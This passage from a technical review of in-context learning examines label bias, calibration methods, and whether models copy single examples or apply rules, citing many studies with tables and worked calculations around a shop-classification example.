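In symbols, for a prompt context $C$ and a query $x$, the method chooses

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{P(y \mid C, x)}{P(y \mid C, \text{N/A})}.$$

In one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave the input "N/A" a probability of 0.618 for "Positive" and 0.382 for "Negative". Suppose a real review then gets 0.58 and 0.42. Without calibration, the answer is "Positive". Calibration divides the review's probabilities by those for "N/A", which gives $0.58/0.618 \approx 0.94$ and $0.42/0.382 \approx 1.10$, so the answer changes to "Negative". It changes because the model gave "Positive" a lower probability for the review than for "N/A", which contains no review. With two labels, this calibration is equivalent to raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618.

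The gains were large, up to 30 percentage points in average accuracy. They also depended on the stand-in text. With one example on film reviews, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.1% when the stand-in was "the" and to 79.4% when it was "the man." For their main results, Zhao and colleagues averaged over three stand-ins. Calibration had these effects on the four tasks where one example had hurt the small GPT-3:

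| Task | Uncalibrated, none | Uncalibrated, one | Calibrated, none | Calibrated, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 44.7 | 33.0 | 63.2 | 59.6 |
| TREC | 31.0 | 24.3 | 38.8 | 36.8 |
| CB | 44.6 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| DBPedia | 36.0 | 25.9 | 38.7 | 61.6 |

The paper reports that calibration removed the loss in three of the four cases, which is true if the calibrated one-shot score is compared with the uncalibrated zero-shot score. But calibration also helps the zero-shot prompt, so it is fairer to compare calibrated scores for both, and then only the DBPedia loss disappears. The losses on AG News and TREC shrink to 3.6 and 2.0 points, less than the typical variation between one example and another. The loss on CB grows to 17 points, so something other than a uniform label bias affected the result there.

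On DBPedia, one example raised calibrated accuracy by 23 points. The example made the model much better at telling the topics apart, but label bias hid the improvement. So the assumption that the example does nothing useful is badly wrong here. If the answers that didn't repeat the example's label were as accurate as the calibrated ones, $r$ was about 0.66 rather than 0.35.

### Estimating the bias from the task's own words

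"N/A" contains none of the words typical of the texts to be classified, and those words can favour a label by themselves. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, strings of random words and asked it to label them "neutral" or "hate". The model showed no preference when the strings were random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the words were drawn at random from a collection of tweets used to test hate-speech detection. In the shop, words like "late" and "cracked" might push the model towards "refund" in the same way, whatever the customer wants.

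Their remedy, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with such strings. It draws words at random from the unlabelled queries until the string is as long as an average query, repeats this 20 times, and averages the label probabilities:

$$\bar{P}(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{j=1}^{20} P(y \mid C, \text{random text}_j).$$

The method then divides the probabilities for each real query by these averages. With eight examples in the prompt, it improved macro F1 by an average of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3 across 24 datasets.

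On three sets of tweets with a strong bias of this kind, the "N/A" method helped little and sometimes did serious harm. Without examples, GPT-J's average macro F1 was 56.0 out of 100. Calibrating with "N/A" lowered it to 30.9, while calibrating with the tweets' own words raised it to 65.9. For an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 given a task instruction and eight examples, "N/A" lowered the score from 64.1 to 56.7, and the tweets' words raised it to 68.1. Fei and colleagues did not test single examples, but the shop's prompt resembles the GPT-3 set-up in using an instruction and an instruction-tuned model.

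### What calibration cannot repair

All these methods rescale the label probabilities by the same factors for every query. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, point out that this only shifts the boundary between labels. With two labels, the queries can be ranked by how strongly the model favours the first, and calibration moves the cutoff without changing the ranking. If the two classes are thoroughly mixed in the ranking, no cutoff separates them. If the ranking is mostly backwards, the best cutoff does no better than chance, as in the paper's illustration, where calibration raises a model's accuracy from 30% to only 50%.

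Gundem and colleagues also learn a factor that can stretch the line or reverse it. To learn it, they hold back some of the examples and have the model classify them using the others. With eight examples on a five-level sentiment task, the factor raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 25% to 44%. They tested the method with four or more examples, and a single example would leave almost nothing to learn from.

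Fixed factors also can't correct errors that depend on the query. Suppose the kettle example makes the model answer "refund" only for messages about kettles and broken lids. The input "N/A" mentions neither, so calibration would neither detect nor fix the problem. Calibration can therefore help identify why an example reduced accuracy. If it removes the loss of accuracy, the example had created a general preference for its label. If the loss remains, one possible explanation is that the model copies the label when the query resembles the example.

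In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models, with 0.8 to 8 billion weights, eight examples all labeled "cat" and then asked about descriptions of dogs, such as "barks, fetches sticks". Accuracy was 12% or less in every model, compared with 51% to 86% when the eight labels were balanced. Contextual calibration removed only part of this loss, leaving a gap of 40 points. A one-shot prompt also contains only one label, but eight identical labels are far stronger evidence that the answer is always "cat". The chat format narrowed the gap to 18 points in an instruction-tuned Llama model with three billion weights, though a Qwen model responded differently.

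Guo and Yuan show that the stand-in text often gives a poor estimate of the bias. With eight examples, four for each label, they found 45 combinations of model and prompt in which the model had collapsed. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. Batch calibration estimates the bias from the model's average preference over a batch of real queries. It balanced the answers in all 45 combinations and restored accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the probabilities contained no usable information about the query once the bias was removed. The drawback of batch calibration for the shop is that it pushes the answers towards an equal split even when most customers want refunds.

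*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that calibration needs a finite set of labels, so it can't help with free-form output. Labels of several tokens need to be calibrated as whole labels, and *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a way to do this.

### Label shifts in newer models

Ahmad and colleagues provide the most direct recent evidence on how the label of a single example affects a model's choice. On one of their video benchmarks, the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted 61.0% of answers when its single example had the verdict "Yes" and 55.9% when the verdict was "No". On the other benchmark, it accepted 78.4% and 71.0%. These differences are consistent with the judge repeating the example's label, but each figure averages only two examples, and on the second benchmark the acceptance rates for the two "No" examples differed by 12 points. The model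 that wrote the answers also saw the example, which may have changed the answers being judged.

With four examples and fixed answers, the mix of labels shifted the judge's verdicts only towards "Yes". When the examples had three "Yes" verdicts and one "No", the judge accepted 86.0% of answers on the first benchmark, while human annotators accepted 56.5%. With three "No" verdicts and one "Yes", it accepted 58.0%. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already favoured "Yes", so extra "Yes" examples changed its verdict on many borderline answers, while extra "No" examples first had to offset that bias. They did not record the probabilities that would confirm this, and the prompt with three "Yes" verdicts also had a different mix of questions. If they are right, an example whose label the model already favours would do the shop more harm than one with another label.

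Showing every label once doesn't prevent such shifts. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, from June 2026, tested whether models recognise Turkish phrases in which a noun carries the meaning and the verb adds little, as in "give inspiration" for "inspire". The test had 49 sentences with such phrases and 98 without. The first prompt defined the two classes, and the second added one example of each.

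| Model | Phrases found, of 49 | False alarms, of 98 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 → 43 | 3 → 61 | 64.6% → 54.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 6 → 24 | 11 → 2 | 63.3% → 81.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 → 41 | 3 → 18 | 66.7% → 82.3% |

After the examples were added, Llama reported the phrases almost everywhere, while Qwen still missed half of them. Their remaining errors were therefore opposite, but all three models had shifted towards the label they had hardly used before. Recency doesn't explain the shift, because the last example in the printed prompt belongs to the other class. The two prompts also word their closing instructions differently, so the examples may not account for the whole shift.

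With examples in the prompt, Llama's accuracy fell by ten points, even though it distinguished the classes better. Without examples it found none of the phrases, and with them it flagged 88% of the sentences that contained one and 62% of those that didn't. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, its accuracy would have risen from about 48% to 63%. So whether the examples help or harm accuracy depends on how common each class is.

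Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, observed a similar shift in how strictly models judge. Four models decided whether chatbot answers were aligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, first with an instruction alone and then with the same instruction and four examples, two for each verdict. For 711 answers that human experts had called partly aligned, neither verdict is simply right, so the verdicts reveal where each model draws the line. The researchers subtracted the percentage judged misaligned from the percentage judged aligned, which makes a higher score more lenient:

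| Judge | Instruction only | With four examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −24.6 | −17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −10.0 | −6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +5.8 | +17.3 |
| Fanar, a Qatari model | +81.6 | +52.2 |

The same fixed set of balanced examples made three judges more lenient and the fourth, Fanar, much stricter. On the clear cases, agreement with the experts barely changed for the first three and improved for Fanar.

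Large commercial models can also use one label almost exclusively. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o classified students into two learning styles based on their conversations with a chatbot. Given several examples, it correctly labelled 112 of the 114 students with the more common style and none of the 39 with the other. It was already biased towards the more common style without examples, and the examples increased that bias.

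The evidence on model size is mixed. According to *RBCorr* (2026), larger and instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly over the labels than smaller and base models do. But Fei and colleagues tested GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion weights on tasks with strong vocabulary bias, and the larger ones did no better. In Liu's experiment, the largest model had the widest gap in accuracy between balanced labels and eight identical labels, but mainly because it did best with balanced labels. With identical labels, almost all the models scored at or near zero, too low to show an effect of size.

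### Length as a cue

Models can also learn to associate a label with the length of the text. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, chose examples so that one class had only short texts and the other only long ones. Accuracy then dropped on queries whose length didn't match the examples of their class. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words was enough to cause this drop. Among OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights, the bias didn't consistently grow or shrink with model size.

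Most of these prompts contained 16 examples, and the effect generally appeared only at around eight. A single example can't show the same contrast, because it has only one length and one label. The kettle message might still lead a model to connect eighteen-word complaints with "refund", but this experiment provides no evidence that it would.

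## Controlled tests of copying and rule use in small and large models

A bias towards the example's label can lower accuracy even if the model never compares the query with the example. The common explanation for one-shot losses is more specific: a small model takes its answer from details of the example, while a large model extracts the rule and applies it. Benchmark scores can't settle this, because they don't show whether an 8B model that gains from an example, or a 70B model that loses, is copying. Several research groups have therefore built prompts in which copying the example and applying the rule give different answers. Most of these prompts don't state the rule and contain more than one example, which limits how far the results apply to a prompt like the shop's.

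### A missing combination of features

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, separated the two strategies by leaving one combination of features out of the examples. A prompt of this kind might read:

```
red circle: dax
red square: dax
blue square: fep
blue circle:
```

The prompt does not state the rule, but colour alone predicts the label in all three examples, and shape does not. A rule-based model ignores shape and answers "fep". An exemplar-based model compares the query with the examples on every feature. The blue circle shares its shape with the red circle and its colour with the blue square, so this model gives each label half the time. Because half of its answers match the rule by chance, researchers can distinguish the two strategies only by the proportion of each label over many queries.

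The researchers first trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial data. Each sequence contained 12 labelled items and a query. If an item's label stayed the same throughout training, so that the network could store it in its weights, the network followed the rule completely on the missing combination. If the network had to get the labels from the sequence, its answers split evenly between the two candidate labels. Random guessing would not have produced this split, because the sequences also included examples of a third label.

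The training task helps explain the even split. Every training query belonged to one of three classes, and each class had already appeared four times in the sequence, so finding the most similar item always gave the right label. A rule would also have worked, but the task didn't require one. Training on sequences that only a rule could solve made the networks more rule-based, but adding layers, attention heads or classes did not.

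Chan and colleagues then gave a similar test to a language model with 70 billion weights, using colour and shape words as the items and nonsense words as the labels. The model might prefer colour or shape for reasons unrelated to the examples, so they added a control prompt in which neither feature predicted the label better than the other. For colour, the measure of rule use was

$$P(\text{follows colour} \mid \text{colour predicts the label}) - P(\text{follows colour} \mid \text{control}),$$

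and they calculated the same difference for shape. A purely exemplar-based model scores zero. The 70B model scored above zero on both features, a 7B model was less rule-based, and a 1B model was close to purely exemplar-based. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language contains enough rule-like structure to teach rule use, but that only larger models pick it up.

This is the best direct support for the claim about size, although it comes from only three models and one artificial task. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and Chan, 2025) also found that large pretrained models can generalize well from information in their prompts, sometimes better than from the same information learned through further training.

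A large model that uses rules may still copy well. *ICLEval* (2024) tested rule learning separately from copying, which it measured on tasks where copying was correct. Larger models were usually better at learning rules, but exact copying had little to do with size. On one copying task, LLaMA-7B scored 0.33 and the similarly sized LLaMA3-8B scored 0.87.

The missing-combination test can't work with one example. If the prompt contains only "red circle: dax", the model can't infer any rule that would make "dax" the wrong answer for a blue circle.

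### Counting copying errors

Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, did test single examples, along with prompts of two, three and four. Their prompts are bare lists of inputs and answers that hide the rule. In one task the answer is the number of vowels in a name, so "New York" goes with 2, "Lyon" with 1, and "Florida" should get 3. If the model answers 1 or 2 for Florida, that counts as a copying error. In general, if $S$ is the set of answers in the prompt, $y$ the correct answer and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer, a copying error requires

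$$\hat{y} \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y} \in S.$$

The definition works well for tasks with open-ended answers, such as forming plurals, because a wrong plural rarely matches one in the prompt by chance. It is unreliable for classification, where chance matches are common. A model that picks at random among the shop's three wrong labels for the login message outputs "refund" a third of the time, even if the kettle example has no influence. With one example per label, every wrong label is in the prompt, so every misclassification would count as a copying error.

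Ali and colleagues show copying rates only in a chart, for three tasks and three small models (GPT2-Small, BLOOM-560M and OPT-1.3B). Most errors in the chart were copies. Without a large model for comparison, their evidence doesn't establish their claim that smaller models suffer most from copying errors.

Their accuracy scores cover more models. These are the percentages for turning a lower-case letter into a capital:

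| Model | One example | Two examples | One example, after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 24 | 96 | 53 |
| GPT2-Medium | 61 | 99 | 78 |
| BLOOM-560M | 76 | 92 | 81 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 65 | 99 | 69 |
| OPT-125M | 2 | 27 | 17 |
| OPT-350M | 24 | 72 | 51 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2 | 73 | 14 |
| OPT-2.7B | 4 | 72 | 12 |

With one example, the larger GPT-2 model did better than the smaller one, the larger BLOOM model did worse, and the best of the four OPT models was the second smallest. Every model improved with a second example, most of them by a lot. As with the shop's numbered codes, a single pair such as "a → A" is consistent with always answering "A", and a second pair rules that out. Some of the one-shot copying may therefore come from the prompt's ambiguity.

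The last column shows the effect of removing what Ali and colleagues call copying neurons. A neuron here is one unit in a layer of the network, and they look for the units that push the model towards answers in the prompt:

1. Collect vowel-counting prompts on which the model makes a copying error.
2. For each one, subtract the total probability of the answers in the prompt from the probability of the correct answer. Call the difference $\Delta L$.
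3. Scale each neuron in a layer up from zero to its actual value $\hat{w}$ in 20 steps, and add up how strongly the size of $\Delta L$ responds:

$$\text{score}(w) = \hat{w} \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial\, |\Delta L|}{\partial w}\right|_{w=\alpha\hat{w}} d\alpha.$$

4. Rescale the scores and average them over the prompts.
5. Set the neurons with the highest scores to zero.

The researchers tried removing between 1% and 10% of the neurons in each layer they examined and kept the setting that gave the best accuracy on other vowel-counting prompts. They then used the pruned model on different tasks without further adjustment.

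Pruning reduced copying errors in the three models in the chart and raised accuracy on most of the 18 tasks. It occasionally lowered accuracy, as when GPT2-Medium's one-shot score on naming the last item in a list fell from 66% to 62%. Removing randomly chosen neurons usually did not help, but it raised GPT2-Small's one-shot score on capital letters from 24% to 34%, about a third of the gain from targeted pruning. Because the targeted neurons were selected using only vowel counting, the results suggest that they also matter for copying in other tasks. It is unknown whether they matter when an instruction states the rule.

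### An answer that appears nowhere in the prompt

The most thorough test of copying requires models to combine parts that the prompt never shows together. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave models a tiny invented language in which word endings express meanings. A shortened prompt of the same kind would be:

```
In this language:
red mip = mip-sa
blue tal = tal-ko
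one jeb = jeb-ri
many gub = gub-tu
red one lod = lod-sa-ri
red many pex = pex-sa-tu
blue one zim = zim-ko-ri
blue many hov =
```

The correct answer is "hov-ko-tu", which combines the ending for "blue" with the ending for "many". No line contains that combination. The closest example, as the researchers define it, is the "blue one" line, and a model that copies its endings answers "hov-ko-ri". The real prompts have eight lines that each define one ending and six that combine two, in shuffled order, with new words and endings every time. These prompts fall between hidden and stated rules, because the examples show every part of the rule but no instruction states it.

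Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities of the copied answer, $p_c$, and the correct one, $p_r$:

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r}.$$

A value of 0.5 means the model favors neither of the two. The researchers also let the models write an answer freely. The table gives both results for all 17 models, with the written answers as percentages of prompts.

| Model | P(copy) | Wrote the copied answer | Wrote the correct answer |
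|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 13 | 1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.75 | 19 | 1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.73 | 36 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.83 | 35 | 1 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 47 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.49 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.10 | 2 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0 | 72 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 1 | 43 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.01 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0 | 93 |
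| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 3 | 1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 4 | 30 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.16 | 2 | 33 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.09 | 2 | 54 |

A model can have a high P(copy) and still rarely write the copied answer. Qwen2.5 0.5B has one of the highest values, yet it wrote the copied answer on only 7% of prompts. On 75% it attached a single ending and stopped. The smallest models often fail before they can copy, because the copied answer also needs two endings in the right order. In the Pythia family, written copies became more common with size, from 13% in the smallest model to 47% in the largest.

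To find out which part of the prompt controlled the choice, the researchers blocked attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier text. Selected words stayed in the prompt, but the model could not attend to them while producing its answer. This had opposite effects on Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3 8B.

With the full prompt, Pythia 2.8B gave the copied answer about eight times the probability of the correct one, averaged on a logarithmic scale. When Yang and colleagues blocked the conflicting ending in the closest example, the correct answer became about 13 times as likely as the copy. Qwen3 8B favored the correct answer by several thousand to one with the full prompt. Blocking the same ending changed little, but blocking the word in the query that asks for the second ending ("many" in the prompt above) made the copy more than four times as likely as the correct answer. Pythia's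 choice therefore depended mainly on the example, and Qwen's on the query. The low-precision arithmetic used for these figures exaggerated the effects in Pythia, but recalculating them at higher precision did not change their direction.

Deleting lines had similar effects. Without the two lines of the closest example, Pythia 2.8B preferred the correct answer by about four to one, while deleting two unrelated lines made almost no difference. The closest example was drawing the model away from an answer that the rest of the prompt supported.

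But removing that pull doesn't enable the model to apply the rule. Yang and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of the requested meaning with one taken from a prompt that asked for the other meaning. The Pythia models they tested wrote the newly requested form on 59% to 69% of prompts that already showed that combination, and on at most 8% of prompts that didn't. Qwen3 8B wrote it on 91% of prompts that didn't show the combination. In another experiment, they trained a 360M model not to attend to the closest example through the ten attention heads that most favoured the copied answer. That attention almost disappeared, but the model still never wrote the correct form. In GPT-3, by contrast, correcting for label repetition sometimes improved classification a lot.

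### Size, training data or model generation

Yang and colleagues say that size doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because Pythia 12B prefers the copy while Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma-3 4B prefer the correct answer. This is right for comparisons between families, but their table also shows a strong size effect within Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, where P(copy) falls with every increase in size. Only Pythia shows no steady decline. Size therefore seems to help if the training supports rule use, and a larger model with unsuitable training can do worse than a much smaller one.

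The amount of training explains part of the gap. Yang and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-2 7B saved during training. The query replaced the closest example as the main influence somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy in a choice among four forms rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began writing the correct form with any regularity at about 3.6 trillion. Pythia's training ended at 300 billion tokens, before the first of these changes, so a longer run might have changed it as well.

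Longer training alone isn't enough. Amber-7B, a model of the same size, still tended to copy after 1.3 trillion tokens, and OLMoE-1B-7B did not switch to the rule at any point in 5 trillion. Comma, another 7B model, had switched and exceeded chance accuracy by 818 billion tokens. The content of the training text or other details of training must matter too. Results from sixteen other models with up to ten billion weights support this, with P(copy) at 0.02 in Marin-8B and 0.76 in BLOOM-7b1.

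Model generation alone is a poor explanation, since newer models usually differ from older ones in both how much text they were trained on and how it was chosen. Qwen2.5 0.5B is newer than every Pythia model and prefers the copy more strongly than most of them.

The best evidence about the effect of training data comes from experiments that keep the model fixed. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-1.7B on ordinary text, and in one version replaced 3% of that text with artificial documents containing definitions of word endings followed by prompts for combinations. In that version, P(copy) fell from 0.82 to nearly zero within 50 million tokens, and after a billion tokens the model wrote the correct form on 99% of prompts. The model remained more likely to copy when trained on ordinary text alone or with real passages that only contained definitions.

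The model learned a narrow skill. The artificial documents closely resembled the test, and similar training of five larger models brought no general improvement on other tasks that require combining known parts. A second kind of training did carry over to classification. The researchers fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises that each contain a definition of a label or rule and a question answerable only from that definition, then tested it on classification prompts with made-up label names. Compared with the same amount of training on the original documents, this raised accuracy by 17.6 points on question types, 17.2 on encyclopedia topics and 3.7 on questions from Yahoo. Accuracy on the word-ending test did not improve. How much a model copies in one kind of prompt therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how it will handle another kind.

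### Learning a changed rule from many examples

A small model that fails to learn a rule from examples isn't necessarily copying them. In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for instance by making "+" mean multiplication or by adding 5 to every result. They tested models with the rule hidden and with the rule described in the prompt. Each accuracy in the table is an average over five sets of 405 problems.

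| Model | Hidden rule, 0 examples | Hidden, 8 | Hidden, 64 | Hidden, 512 | Stated rule, 0 examples | Stated, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.9 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 16.9 | 43.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 19.0 | 29.4 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 47.8 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.7 | 63.5 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19.7 | 33.0 | 45.2 | 49.3 | 69.8 | 73.2 |
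| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.7 | 42.3 | 51.2 | 57.6 | 72.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 51.1 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 96.4 |

A model that ignores the changed rule and uses ordinary arithmetic still gets about 20% of the problems right by coincidence. With the rule hidden, 64 examples raised accuracy from 17.4% to only 19.4% for the 1.5B model, and from 19.0% to 34.7% for the 7B model. The larger Qwen models mostly gained more, although the 32B model did better than the 72B model.

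This supports the part of the claim about larger models being better at extracting rules, but it doesn't show small models copying. O'Brien and colleagues found that the less capable models often continued to give the ordinary arithmetic answer, which means they made too little use of the examples. The study has no separate count of answers taken from the examples. The 0.5B model also had trouble with the required answer format. Without examples, 64% of its outputs were unusable, so its scores are weak evidence about either copying or rule use.

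Training also affected the results. A version of the 7B model with extra mathematics training reached only 20.4% with 64 examples, 14 points below the general version of the same size. The extra practice with ordinary arithmetic may have made it harder for the model to stop giving the ordinary answers.

### Misleading examples and larger models

Some experiments suggest that larger models can be more easily misled by irrelevant cues in the examples. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, put four labelled texts in the prompt and added a meaningless cue, such as a neutral word, to those with one of the labels. They then added the cue to queries from the other class. A model that had linked the cue to the label would get these queries wrong. On film reviews with a word cue, GPT2-large lost 51 points and GPT2-base lost almost none. In the OPT family,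 the model with 1.3 billion weights lost 6 points and the one with 13 billion lost 21.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. The GPT-2 comparison is weak support, because GPT2-base classified the original reviews no better than chance. It had apparently learned nothing from the examples, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose. The OPT results are better evidence but are mixed. When the cue was a whole sentence and the texts were product reviews, the largest model lost 35 points, less than the three smaller ones, which lost between 49 and 59. In prompts with eight examples, a cue that appeared in only one example lowered accuracy more than a cue that appeared in four.

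A single example can also mislead a model about the rule itself. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) had models work out a hidden arithmetic operation from up to eight examples, one of which used the wrong operation, such as multiplication instead of addition. In a second task, models had to work out the meanings of invented words. Across both tasks, one wrong example among mostly correct ones lowered accuracy by 16 points on average.

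In the arithmetic task, 81% of Qwen3-4B's new errors and 71% of Llama-3.2-3B's followed the wrong example's operation, though some would do so by chance because there are only a few operations to choose from. In these errors, the model extracts a rule from the wrong example and applies it to the new numbers. The resulting answer can be one that appears nowhere in the prompt, so these errors are not copies in the sense that Ali and colleagues use. The harm occurred in models from 0.6B to 8B, so the ability to extract rules did not prevent it within that range.

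### When the instruction states the rule

A small model can apply a stated rule that it could not have inferred from examples, so trouble inferring rules is a poor predictor of failure when the prompt states the rule, as the shop's does. In *MATHEMAGIC*, the 1.5B Qwen model scored 43.1% with a stated rule and no examples, more than twice its score with a hidden rule and 64 examples.

Adding 512 examples to the stated rule lowered the scores of the 0.5B and 1.5B models by 3.4 points each and raised those of all the larger models, though by only 0.1 points in the 72B model. The common explanation predicts this pattern, but the result is far from a test of it, because 512 examples make a very long prompt and O'Brien and colleagues don't say whether the extra errors were copies. They suggest that the examples distracted the small models. More unusable outputs could also explain some of the loss,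 at least in the 0.5B model.

Small models also ignore stated rules when the prompt has no example to copy. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told models, in prompts without examples, to do something unusual, such as choosing a wrong option in a multiple-choice test or reporting the opposite of a text's sentiment. They counted how often a model gave the normal answer anyway, on questions it could answer correctly under normal instructions. On a reading test, the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion weights, did so 96% of the time, while the model with 27 billion did so 4% of the time. The trend was similar on most of the other tests. A small model that gets a one-shot query wrong may therefore have ignored the instruction, as it would have without the example.

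An instruction doesn't reliably prevent copying either. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied small models that operate software by writing commands. After a command failed, the prompt contained the command and an error message, and all six models became more likely to write the same command again. Most of the effect came from the presence of the command's text, regardless of the message that followed. Telling the models not to repeat a failed command did not reduce the effect. Within the SmolLM2 family, the effect shrank with size, from 21.7 units of log-probability at 135M to 16.1 at 360M and 11.7 at 1.7B. Here a single item in the prompt does produce copying, but the largest of the six models has only 1.7 billion weights, and a long command gives a model much more text to reproduce than a one-word label does.

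The few comparisons that combine instructions with a small number of examples show no simple relation to model size. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) gave 20 instruction-tuned models simple directives with and without three examples. Twelve produced more acceptable answers with the examples. In the Qwen family, the 1.5B, 3B, 32B and 72B models benefited, but the 0.5B, 7B and 14B models did not. A preliminary study, *Understanding How Model Size Affects Few-shot Instruction Prompting* (2022), found that larger InstructGPT models followed an instruction about word meanings less well than smaller ones when the prompt had only one or two examples. More examples helped the larger models most.

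None of these experiments compares a stated classification rule alone with the same rule plus exactly one example across several sizes of one model family, with separate results for queries that resemble the example and queries that don't. The shop could run this test with queries like the lid question, which resembles the kettle example, and the login message, which doesn't. If small models copy because of the resemblance, adding the kettle example should increase "refund" answers more for queries like the lid question, and the difference should shrink as the models get larger.

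## Examples added to a prompt that already states the rule

The experiments most similar to the shop's prompt add examples to an instruction that is already sufficient, but most of them involve code, reasoning, conversation or question answering, and most add three or five examples instead of one.

### Code: one faulty program, thousands of wrong outputs

*FindStatBench* (Dan, July 2026) tests models on writing short Python programs that compute mathematical functions. Each prompt describes a function in words and shows up to five inputs with their correct outputs. Dan then runs each program on many other inputs. Some functions return a number, and others, called maps, turn one mathematical object into another.

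For 199 of the tasks, Dan varied the number of examples in the prompts for Qwen3-235B, an instruction-tuned model with 235 billion weights:

| Examples | Correct outputs, all tasks | Number tasks | Maps | Tasks solved perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.1% | 50.4% | 70.8% | 70 |
| 1 | 53.7% | 58.6% | 50.7% | 80 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 58.7% | 44.7% | 78 |
| 5 | 49.1% | 58.2% | 43.5% | 77 |

With one example, the share of correct outputs fell by 9.4 points, yet the model solved ten more tasks perfectly. Both can happen because some tasks have far more test inputs than others, and a faulty program can get nearly all of its task's inputs wrong. According to Dan, three maps caused the whole loss on maps. The model's programs for them were perfect without examples, but with five examples they were right on only 0.06%, 1.1% and 12.7% of the inputs. One of these maps has 61,219 test inputs and accounts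 for about three quarters of the outputs lost on the three, so a single program explains most of the 14-point fall with five examples. Dan gives no one-example results for these maps, but the 20-point fall on maps with one example is about what a faulty program for the largest map would cause by itself.

If every task counts equally, the examples did no harm and may have helped, but the gain of ten tasks could be due to chance. For instance, if one example had fixed 30 tasks and broken 20, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.20.

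Dan prints the programs for one of the three maps, the conjugate of a partition. A partition writes a whole number as a sum in descending order, such as 7 = 4 + 2 + 1. If we draw it as rows of four, two and one dots, the columns contain three, two, one and one dots, so the conjugate is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1. The standard algorithm goes through the columns and counts the rows that reach each one. Without examples, the model wrote exactly this. With five examples, it wrote a program that works as follows:

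1. Make a list of zeros, one for each column, to hold the counts.
2. Before counting anything, delete zeros from the end of the list, which empties it.
3. Try to add 1 to the first count, which no longer exists, and crash.

Only the empty partition avoids the crash, which fits the program's score of one correct output in 1,739.

Dan calls this a structurally different algorithm. He suggests that the long examples led the model to infer the rule from them, although it had already learned the standard method. The printed program only partly supports this. Without step 2, it would count the same rows as the standard algorithm and give the right answer. The examples seem to have led the model from a correct program to a broken version of the same algorithm, perhaps because it was matching its output to the lists in the prompt.

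Dan points out that the three programs failed on all five examples in their own prompts, so copying the examples doesn't explain the failure either. The examples were more useful as tests. On the full benchmark of 2,329 tasks, Dan ran the model's programs on the examples in their prompts and returned each failing program to the model once for correction. This raised the share of perfectly solved tasks from 37.8% to 42.7%.

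### Reasoning: a football match with altered rules

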